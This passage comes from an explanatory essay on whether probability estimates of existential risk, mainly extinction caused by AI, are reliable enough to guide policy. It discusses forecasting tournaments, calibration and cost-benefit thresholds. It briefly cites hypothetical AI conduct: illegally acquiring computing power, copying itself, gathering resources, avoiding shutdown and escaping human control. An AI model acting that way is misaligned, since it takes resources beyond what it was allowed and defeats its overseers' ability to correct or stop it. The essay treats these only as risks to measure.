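The essay also explains where such different starting points could come from. Many theories of reasoning give simpler hypotheses a higher prior, but how simple a hypothesis is depends on the language it is written in. The essay measures simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that expresses a model, with each extra bit halving the model's prior. If the 0.1% model takes ten more bits than the 20% model in one language, its prior is about a thousand times lower, and averaging over both models gives an estimate of 20%. If the 20% model takes ten more bits in another language, the average is 0.12%. Averaging over the models therefore doesn't remove the dependence on language.

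That calculation is correct, but nobody knows how many bits separate two real worldviews. The essay uses Bostrom and Yudkowsky as examples, though it notes that both draw on several frameworks and that their positions are not formal languages. The argument shows that large disagreements could persist between perfect reasoners, but it gives no reason to think that the actual disagreements are of that kind.

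An existential catastrophe has to be permanent, but no finite stretch of history can prove that a loss is permanent, since people might recover later. The essay also proves that any workable test for permanence must misclassify some futures. This is a fair point about collapses and dystopias, which Ord's figure includes, but it hardly affects extinction, because a species that has died out doesn't recover. Even for collapses, the proof gives only a minimum error, which halves with every bit added to the definition. The proof doesn't show that an ordinary definition, such as no recovery within 10,000 years, would be wrong often enough to matter.

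### Testing it on near misses

The central argument depends on the rival models making the same predictions about everything short of the catastrophe. Many don't.

Models can differ in the probability they give to years without a catastrophe. If one model puts the risk of nuclear war at 1% a year and another at 0.01%, the 81 years since 1945 favour the lower estimate by only 2.2 to 1. After 500 years without a nuclear war the ratio would be 145 to 1, and after a thousand about 21,000 to 1. The essay says that a thousand safe years of AI would leave the priors unchanged, but that holds only for models that put the danger entirely in the future.

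Models can also make different predictions about precursors, which can provide evidence much faster. Suppose a missile warning system has recorded 100 false alarms. Under one model, each false alarm has a 1% chance of getting past the first check, and under the other, it has a 10% chance. If 8 of the 100 got past, the evidence favours the more dangerous model by about 15,600 to 1, without anyone having to observe a war. Concorde's burst tyres were evidence of this kind before its first fatal crash.

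The essay accepts this. As a remedy, it proposes that rival camps agree in advance on an event that must come before the catastrophe, and on whether that event should raise or lower everyone's estimate. Its examples include a new disease spreading steadily from person to person and an AI system illegally acquiring $100 million worth of computing power.

The difficult part is agreeing on whether new evidence should raise or lower the estimate. Suppose a company's new AI model finds a large number of unknown security flaws in software. One camp thinks this shows that AI abilities are growing faster than our means of controlling them, and raises its estimate. The other thinks the warning will push governments to regulate, and lowers its estimate. The essay concludes that more evidence can drive the two camps further apart, perhaps permanently. But the second camp has now predicted that governments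 will act. If several such warnings pass and governments do nothing, its model becomes less credible relative to the first camp's, provided that both camps wrote down beforehand what they expected.

The essay's argument does apply to the last step of most chains, but the essay is wrong to treat every step as equally cut off from evidence. False alarms can show how often an alarm gets past each check, but not what a president would do if one got past them all. They also can't narrow the range of 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 35 for the share of nuclear wars that end in permanent collapse or extinction. Models that make the same predictions about every war short of that outcome have a likelihood ratio of 1, so the estimate for that step depends on the prior.

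### When there are many predictions

Some recent work in statistics is more optimistic about the reference class problem. In *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, Roth and Tolbert (2025) consider a hospital with two models that each predict every patient's chance of returning within 12 weeks. Both models fit the data for every group anyone has checked, yet they disagree about many patients. The hospital would apparently have to choose between them arbitrarily.

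Roth and Tolbert show that when two models disagree, the cases they disagree on form a new reference class that can be used to test both. Suppose a hospital has two models that predict each patient's risk of returning. For 1,000 patients, the first model predicts a clearly higher risk than the second, with averages of 30% and 10%. However many of them return, at least one model's average must be off by ten percentage points or more. If 120 return, the actual rate is 12%, and the hospital can lower the first model's predictions for that group by 18 points. It then looks for the next group on which the models disagree.

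Each correction reduces a model's average squared error. Since that error can't fall below zero, the process has to stop, and it stops only when the models' predictions nearly agree. In one of Roth and Tolbert's examples, the predictions end up within five percentage points of each other for 95% of people. This takes on the order of 800 rounds and 34,000 cases.

Roth and Tolbert's method doesn't work for human extinction. Two people who disagree about the probability of extinction define a class by their disagreement, but that class has only one member, and nobody could record the result if extinction happened. Roth and Tolbert say that their method does not solve the reference class problem for an individual prediction.

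The method would struggle even with lesser catastrophes, because it needs 34,000 events and Steinhardt's strict list has 17. That requirement also assumes a tolerance of five percentage points, which is far too loose because it would count estimates of 0.1% and 4% as agreeing. Tightening the tolerance to half a point would take about 3,000 times as many cases, or roughly 100 million. The method might still be useful for common precursors, such as false alarms or laboratory infections, if enough of them were on record.

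### Probabilities as the output of a model

Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, goes further and denies that the reference class problem is a problem. In his account, every probability comes from a prediction method, which simplifies a situation and then turns the simplified version into a number. For example, doctors told the actress Angelina Jolie that she had an 87% risk of breast cancer. They had presumably simplified her case to that of a woman with a certain genetic mutation and looked up the rate for such women. Höltgen thinks she could reasonably call it her own risk, as long as she understood that another method could have given a different number.

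This goes a step beyond Hájek, because the probability can vary even after the class is chosen. Two mortality tables can give different rates for the same kind of person. Similarly, the years since 1945 give an estimate of 55% with Laplace's prior and 33% with the Jeffreys prior.

Höltgen judges a method by its calibration, which he defines for a finite set of events:

sum of the predictions = number of events that occur

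If rain forecasts are calibrated, it rains on 30 of every 100 days given a 30% chance of rain. Calibration makes probabilities useful because it lets people work out in advance how a policy will turn out. Suppose carrying an umbrella on a dry day causes someone 1 unit of annoyance, and getting wet without one causes 3. They will be less annoyed on average if they carry it whenever the chance of rain is above 25%. If the forecasts are calibrated both on the days they carry it and on the days they don't, their total annoyance over the year will equal the total they calculated.

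On this account, people should choose whichever method they expect to be calibrated on the events they care about, and they don't need to find the one true reference class. For insurers and weather forecasters, this is a convincing answer.

Höltgen's result does not apply to a single event. A prediction about one event is calibrated only if it is 0 or 1, so a prediction of 1 in 6 cannot be. The result also requires calibration among events with equal stakes, which is why the umbrella example uses days that all matter equally. Grouping Ord's estimate with five unrelated predictions of 1 in 6 would therefore not help, even if one of the six came true. No other event has stakes equal to those of human extinction, so being right about five elections would not make up for being wrong about extinction.

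Höltgen concedes that calibration is too much to hope for across only a few high-stakes decisions, such as a choice of cancer treatment. He still thinks that a method's good record gives some reason, however weak, to trust its next prediction. That helps with asteroids, because astronomers have predicted a great many orbits. It gives little support to the four largest entries in Ord's table, because neither Ord nor anyone else has a record of judging questions of that kind. Höltgen calls the absence of a trusted method Knightian uncertainty, after the economist Frank Knight, who distinguished measurable risks from unmeasurable uncertainties.

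## Whether figures this uncertain can guide policy

Governments have to decide whether to act on these risks while philosophers still disagree about what the probabilities mean. A 10% chance of AI causing human extinction within a few decades would be an emergency, but governments would have to weigh a 0.01% chance against many other problems. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments shouldn't rely on either figure.

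The two computer scientists object to justifying policy with a probability that the forecaster can't explain. They argue that a government that restricts the open release of AI models takes something away from the people who would have used them, so it owes those people a reason they could accept, and an unexplained number doesn't meet that standard. They don't object to forecasting as research, and they largely accept that a unique event can have a probability.

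### Why AI is harder than asteroids

A forecaster can defend a number by pointing to similar past cases, by deriving it from a model of how the event would happen, or by showing a record of good forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor think all three fail for extinction by AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that there is never a single correct reference class, and treat the problem as a matter of degree. Estimates of a driver's accident risk might vary by 20% with the choice of past data, and an insurer can tolerate that. The problem is worse for political events. When Greece seemed about to leave the euro in 2015, a forecaster could have used failed negotiations, withdrawals from international agreements or forced changes of currency as the reference class. For AI, people have proposed animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none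 of these provides any evidence about whether somebody will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

The fate of the mammoths is at least weak evidence about what happens to animals that meet a more capable species. But estimates from that reference class vary so widely that a government would probably struggle to defend a law with one of them.

Researchers have a usable model for estimating the risk from asteroids. Astronomers have recorded thousands of small impacts, and they use the relationship between an impact's energy and its frequency to estimate how often much larger ones happen. Data from nuclear tests help them calculate how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests worldwide. Nothing comparable exists for AI. Some researchers have estimated when computers will match the human brain's computing power, but their assumptions are much shakier, and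 we couldn't tell from the answer whether people would stay in control.

The remaining basis for these estimates is personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". A good record can be a reason to trust a forecaster on similar questions, but few people would believe someone with an excellent record on elections who predicted that aliens would land within a year. Narayanan and Kapoor think the same is true of predictions of extinction. They add that even on ordinary questions, a habit of exaggerating rare risks is hard to detect from a forecaster's score.

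### The forecaster who never goes below 1%

Their argument for this uses two imaginary forecasters, F and G, who predict different sets of events. In both sets, the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always gives the true probability. G does too, except that G says 1% whenever the true probability is lower than that. G's forecast for a one-in-a-million event is therefore 10,000 times too high. The question is how many forecasts it would take for F to have a 95% chance of the better average score.

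Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster receives the logarithm of the probability they gave to whatever happened. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with 1 for an event that happened and 0 for one that didn't. Write ε for G's floor of 0.01. The two forecasters' methods differ only for a share ε of events. On those events, F's expected advantage is of order ε under the logarithmic score and ε² under the Brier score. Averaged over all events, it shrinks to ε² and ε³. Meanwhile, luck moves an average of N scores by about √(0.1/N). For F's advantage to stand out from luck, N has to be of the order of

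1/ε⁴ = 100 million forecasts (logarithmic score)

1/ε⁶ = 1 trillion forecasts (Brier score)

Nobody will ever make that many forecasts, so Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that exaggeration of this kind is undetectable.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that F and G predict different events. Nearly all the luck then comes from questions on which their methods agree. In a real tournament, people answer the same questions, so the luck cancels out wherever two forecasts are identical. Repeating the calculation for shared questions gives roughly 110,000 forecasts under the logarithmic score, and about 99% of them make no difference to the comparison. An organiser who asked only about events with a true probability below 1% would need roughly 1,100 forecasts.

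In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, an economist who studies forecasting, asked Rodriguez for the chance that an American dies of a bee or wasp sting. She guessed less than one in a million. After he told her that the figure for lightning was about 1 in 300,000, she changed her answer to 1 in 70,000, close to the true figure of about 1 in 50,000.

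So it is possible to find out who exaggerates rare risks in general, but it is harder to find out whether someone who is good at estimating deaths from stings is also good at estimating the risk of extinction. This is the reference class problem again, applied to forecasts instead of catastrophes, and Narayanan and Kapoor's objection holds here.

They also suspect that published estimates are too high. People who think AI could change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction may be more likely to take up forecasting. The logarithmic score could also push estimates up, because a forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens receives an infinite penalty. This last point is weaker than it looks, because the score rewards people for reporting the average of their range. Someone evenly split between 0.01% and 10% should say about 5%, which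 is above the middle of what many people would call their belief but is the right number for weighing costs against benefits.

### The 2022 tournament

Narayanan and Kapoor's main evidence that judgements vary wildly comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which they consider the best exercise of its kind. The Forecasting Research Institute, where Karger is a research director, ran it from June to October 2022 with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, nuclear war, disease and other hazards. Participants first made forecasts alone, then worked in teams of only superforecasters or only experts, then in mixed teams, and finally saw other teams' forecasts. They could revise their numbers at every stage, and the organisers paid prizes for the most useful explanations.

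The long-range forecasts could not be scored until 2100, so the organisers rewarded participants for predicting what the others would say. This encourages effort, but it can also reward people for knowing their colleagues. According to a summary by the Institute and Rose Hadshar, the superforecasters did better than the experts at this mainly because they were better at predicting other superforecasters.

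These were the median forecasts for 2100, with extinction defined to include any fall in the human population below 5,000:

| Outcome by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.5% | 0.07% |
| Extinction from natural causes | 0.004% | 0.004% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Death of at least 10% of humanity within five years | 20% | 9% |

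The two groups agreed about natural causes, for which there is a long record, and their figure lies within the range estimated from species survival. Their figures for mass death differed by a factor of about two, and Steinhardt's curve, at 0.2% a year, falls between them at 14% for the same 78 years. Their medians for extinction by AI, where people can't agree on a reference class, differed by a factor of eight. The AI experts disagreed even more among themselves. A quarter of them gave 0.25% or less and a quarter gave 12% or more. The superforecasters' quartiles were almost zero and 1%.

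Over months of discussion, the superforecasters' median forecast for extinction by AI went from 0.5% to 0.38%, and the AI experts' from 6% to 3%. Karger warns that news during the tournament may explain part of the experts' drop. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither group materially changed the other's views. They think this would be puzzling if participants had been weighing evidence methodically, but less so if they were looking for evidence that confirmed their views, on questions where a wrong answer would never embarrass them.

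A follow-up study led by Josh Rosenberg gave participants a better chance to resolve the disagreement. It brought together 11 people sceptical about AI risk and 11 concerned about it for about eight weeks of reading, written debate and video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on it. At the start, the sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 was 0.1% and the concerned group's was 25%, and the two groups were almost as far apart at the end.

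The disagreement, as Karger explains it, is a case of reference class tennis. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, so they needed a lot of persuading that this century would be different. The concerned group started from the arrival of humans, which had wiped out other species. By the end, each side understood the other's argument, but neither had a reason to give up its own starting point. They also didn't expect events to settle the disagreement soon. The most useful of the questions due to be answered by 2030 would narrow the 25-percentage-point gap between them by only about one point.

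The two groups agreed on more than a reader might expect from those numbers, and much of their dispute was about timing. Both gave roughly a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in at least 95% of economically relevant areas. The sceptics saw a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction or another disaster on the scale of halving the population within the next thousand years, compared with 40% for the concerned group.

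A survey of the public produced the most worrying result for anyone who wants to use these numbers. Several hundred people recruited online gave a median of 2% for extinction by AI by 2100, between the experts' and the superforecasters' figures. After the researchers showed them the probabilities of eight or ten rare events and asked again, the median fell to 1 in 30 million, about 600,000 times lower. When the researchers removed the rarest events from the list, several people chose the lowest number still on it, so they may have meant only that the risk was very small. The researchers hadn't tried this on the experts or superforecasters, so nobody knows how far their numbers would have fallen.

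### What the later scores showed

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that experts and superforecasters had both underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters by more. Experts had given AI systems an 8.6% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and superforecasters 2.3%, but AI systems did so in July 2025. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology, for example about the price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity. Overall, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individuals in neither group beat a simple rule that continued the existing trend.

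Across the participants, accuracy on the short-range questions had almost no correlation with estimates of long-term risk, so the experts' better performance on AI doesn't support the conclusion that they are also right about extinction. The next set of questions will resolve in 2030.

The superforecasters' figure may also be out of date for a more indirect reason. In a survey after the tournament, they gave a median of 0.225% for extinction by AI by 2100, but 1% on the assumption that AI able to replace human labour arrives by 2070. The experts' figure rose from 2% to 6% on the same assumption. By the groups' own reasoning, both estimates should be higher if such AI now seems more likely to arrive by 2070. That could make the superforecasters' figure about four times as high, though still below the experts'.

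Individual estimates remain far apart. In October 2026, the AI researcher Geoffrey Irving put the chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50% in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*. That is more than 130 times the superforecasters' median from 2022, though one person's estimate cannot replace a new survey.

People also interpret the same number very differently. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as an optimist because she put the chance of AI causing human extinction at only about 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would reserve that word for people whose estimates are about a thousand times lower.

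### Doing nothing also assumes a probability

Karger argues that decision makers rely on forecasts even when the numbers are so bad that a government might prefer to ignore them. A minister who spends nothing on a risk, for example, has acted as though it were small. Publishing a number at least lets other people see the assumption and dispute it.

The philosopher Huw Price (2023) argues in *Big Bang, Low Bar* that the more disastrous a failure would be, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. His example is the *Challenger* launch. NASA's managers said they aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000, while engineers put it at about 1 in 100. Nobody had run large trials, so the decision whether to launch had to be made using rough estimates from the people who knew the booster seals best.

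Price disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor mainly about who has to prove their case. Price quotes the philosopher Heather Douglas, who contrasts an emergency room with a criminal court. Missing a heart attack can be fatal, so doctors treat many people who turn out not to have had one. Courts consider convicting an innocent person worse than freeing a guilty one, so they let some guilty people go. Price thinks extinction risk is like the emergency room, so the people who dismiss it need very strong evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor treat restrictions on AI more like a conviction, and put the burden of proof on whoever wants to limit other people's freedom.

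Comparisons to hospital observation and to a criminal conviction are both reasonable, for different measures. Funding research or better monitoring is like keeping a patient in overnight, because little is lost if the fear turns out to be groundless. Banning a technology is much closer to a conviction. Which comparison fits depends on how much the response would sacrifice, as well as on the size of the possible disaster.

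Price himself discusses a well-known danger in his principle. If a big enough disaster makes even a tiny probability important, anyone can block anything by describing a big enough disaster. Philosophers call this Pascal's mugging, after an imaginary mugger who has no weapon but promises the victim an astronomical reward for handing over a wallet. However much the victim doubts the mugger, a larger promise can always outweigh the doubt. Narayanan and Kapoor see the same danger in arguments that count everyone who might ever be born as a victim of extinction, since almost any probability then outweighs every other concern.

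Price answers that people should consider the expertise of whoever raises the alarm, which is sensible, and that the claimed probabilities for AI are "very far from tiny". This second point depends on the estimates whose reliability is in dispute. Given the survey in which 2% became 1 in 30 million, it needs more support than Price gives it.

Price also suggests a limit based on commercial aviation, which has about one serious accident per 10 million flights. As a very crude upper bound, he would accept no more risk than that from AI that threatens the species. With eight billion people, a 1 in 10 million chance of extinction amounts to 800 expected deaths, close to the 1,000 that Ord and colleagues used to illustrate an acceptable limit for the Large Hadron Collider. But the aviation rate is per flight, and it is unclear what the equivalent of a flight would be for AI. If the limit applied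 to each AI model, ten models a year at that limit would add up to a 1 in 10,000 chance of extinction over a century. Applying the limit to the century as a whole would be a thousand times stricter.

A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out that uncertainty also weakens the case against restrictions. They say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, but if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how they can be confident about that. High stakes don't remove this difficulty, which also affects Price's argument. If a restriction might make extinction more likely, for instance by pushing the work somewhere less careful, then Price's low bar for taking risks seriously applies to the restriction too.

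### One decision at different estimates

Suppose a government is considering a measure that would cut the risk of extinction by AI by a hundredth of its current level, for example from 10% to 9.9%. It values each of eight billion lives at $10 million. The benefit is then

risk × 1/100 × 8 billion × $10 million = risk × $800 trillion

The measure is worth $80 billion if the risk is 0.01% and $80 trillion if it is 10%. If it costs $10 billion, it is worthwhile at both ends of this range, so the government can approve it without deciding which estimate is right. If it costs $1 trillion, it is worthwhile at the high end but not the low end.

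Dividing each programme's cost by $800 trillion gives the lowest risk at which it pays for itself. This threshold is 0.00125% (1 in 80,000) for the $10 billion programme and 0.125% (1 in 800) for the $1 trillion programme. The government then needs to judge only whether the risk is above or below the threshold, which is much easier than estimating the risk itself.

The table applies both thresholds to some of the published figures. These figures cover somewhat different periods. The sceptics' and Ord's figures are for existential catastrophe, which the table values as if it always killed everyone.

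| Source of the estimate | Risk from AI | Value of the measure | Worth $10 billion? | Worth $1 trillion? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public, after seeing rare events | 1 in 30 million | $27 million | no | no |
| Known extinction threats (Freitas-Groff) | 0.0054% | $43 billion | yes | no |
| Sceptics in the follow-up study | 0.1% | $800 billion | yes | no |
| Superforecasters | 0.38% | $3 trillion | yes | yes |
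| AI experts | 3% | $24 trillion | yes | yes |
| Displaced species (Freitas-Groff) | 6.7% | $54 trillion | yes | yes |
| Ord | 10% | $80 trillion | yes | yes |

The cheaper programme fails only with the public's revised figure, which deserves little weight because it changed with the list that people saw. The superforecasters' and AI experts' estimates differ by a factor of eight but support the same decision on both programmes. They would support different decisions on a programme that cost $10 trillion, for which the threshold is 1.25%. Karger recommends checking whether a conclusion holds with either group's number. If it does, the disagreement doesn't matter for that decision. If it doesn't, the person deciding should be less confident.

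Averaging the estimates in the $1 trillion case doesn't provide the kind of public justification that Narayanan and Kapoor ask for. If the choice is between 0.01% and 10%, the average exceeds the threshold for anyone who gives the higher figure more than about a 1.2% chance of being right. The decision then depends on whether to give a disputed estimate 1% or 2% of the weight, and nobody can show which is correct.

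The other inputs are uncertain too. At $1 million a life, both thresholds would be ten times higher, and the $10 billion programme would narrowly fail to justify its cost at a risk of 0.01%. The weakest input is probably the assumption that the risk falls by a hundredth. If it fell by only a ten-thousandth, the cheaper programme would be worth just $800 million at the low end. If the measure instead increased the risk by a hundredth, it would do $80 trillion of damage at the high end, so a higher estimate of the risk would strengthen the case against it.

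### Measures that hold up across the range

Narayanan and Kapoor proposed a stricter test in 2024, under which a policy should suit a range of risk estimates and do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible. A programme whose only benefit is preventing extinction can't pass, however cheap it is. Better defences against cyberattacks could pass, because they would also stop ordinary criminals. The reader who said that uncertainty cuts both ways suggested adding the opposite test, that a policy should be good on balance if the risk is high. That seems right, since a policy that is harmless if the risk is low could still be badly inadequate if the risk is high.

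Their view of AI has changed since then. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compared AI to electricity and the internet and rejected treating it like a separate species, the comparison behind the class of displaced species. By November 2026, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan called advanced AI transformative and expected its abilities to keep improving quickly. They now take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, and plan to measure progress towards it. In their first tests, expert reviewers rejected the papers that AI agents had written. They still expect people and organisations to change more slowly than the technology.

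Their approach to policy has changed less. They favour many kinds of defence besides making AI systems pursue the intended goals, and consider society's resilience the most neglected. This fits the advice from 2024, because recovering well from shocks benefits a society whether or not AI threatens extinction. They also concede that slowing the pace of change can provide valuable time, but they don't want preserving the status quo to become a goal in itself.

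The tournament's participants also agreed more about what to do than about the probabilities. When asked to divide an extra $10,000 and the time of 100 new researchers among the extinction risks, both groups gave AI the largest share of each. The superforecasters put nuclear war first only at the end of the tournament, when they had to divide $50 billion in a world that was spending nothing on any of the risks.

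A government could agree in advance on what evidence would change its decision about an expensive measure that passes a cost-benefit test only at high estimates of the risk. In the follow-up study, the sceptics gave only about a 1% chance that, by 2030, an independent evaluator would find that leading AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. But they said that such a finding would raise their estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 1%. That would raise the value of the measure from $800 billion to $8 trillion, well above its $1 trillion cost, so the sceptics' estimate would support the programme, as the concerned group's already does. The plan would work only if the evidence arrived early enough to act on and the sceptics did change their minds. Karger says he has seen no good data on whether people can predict how new information will change their own forecasts.
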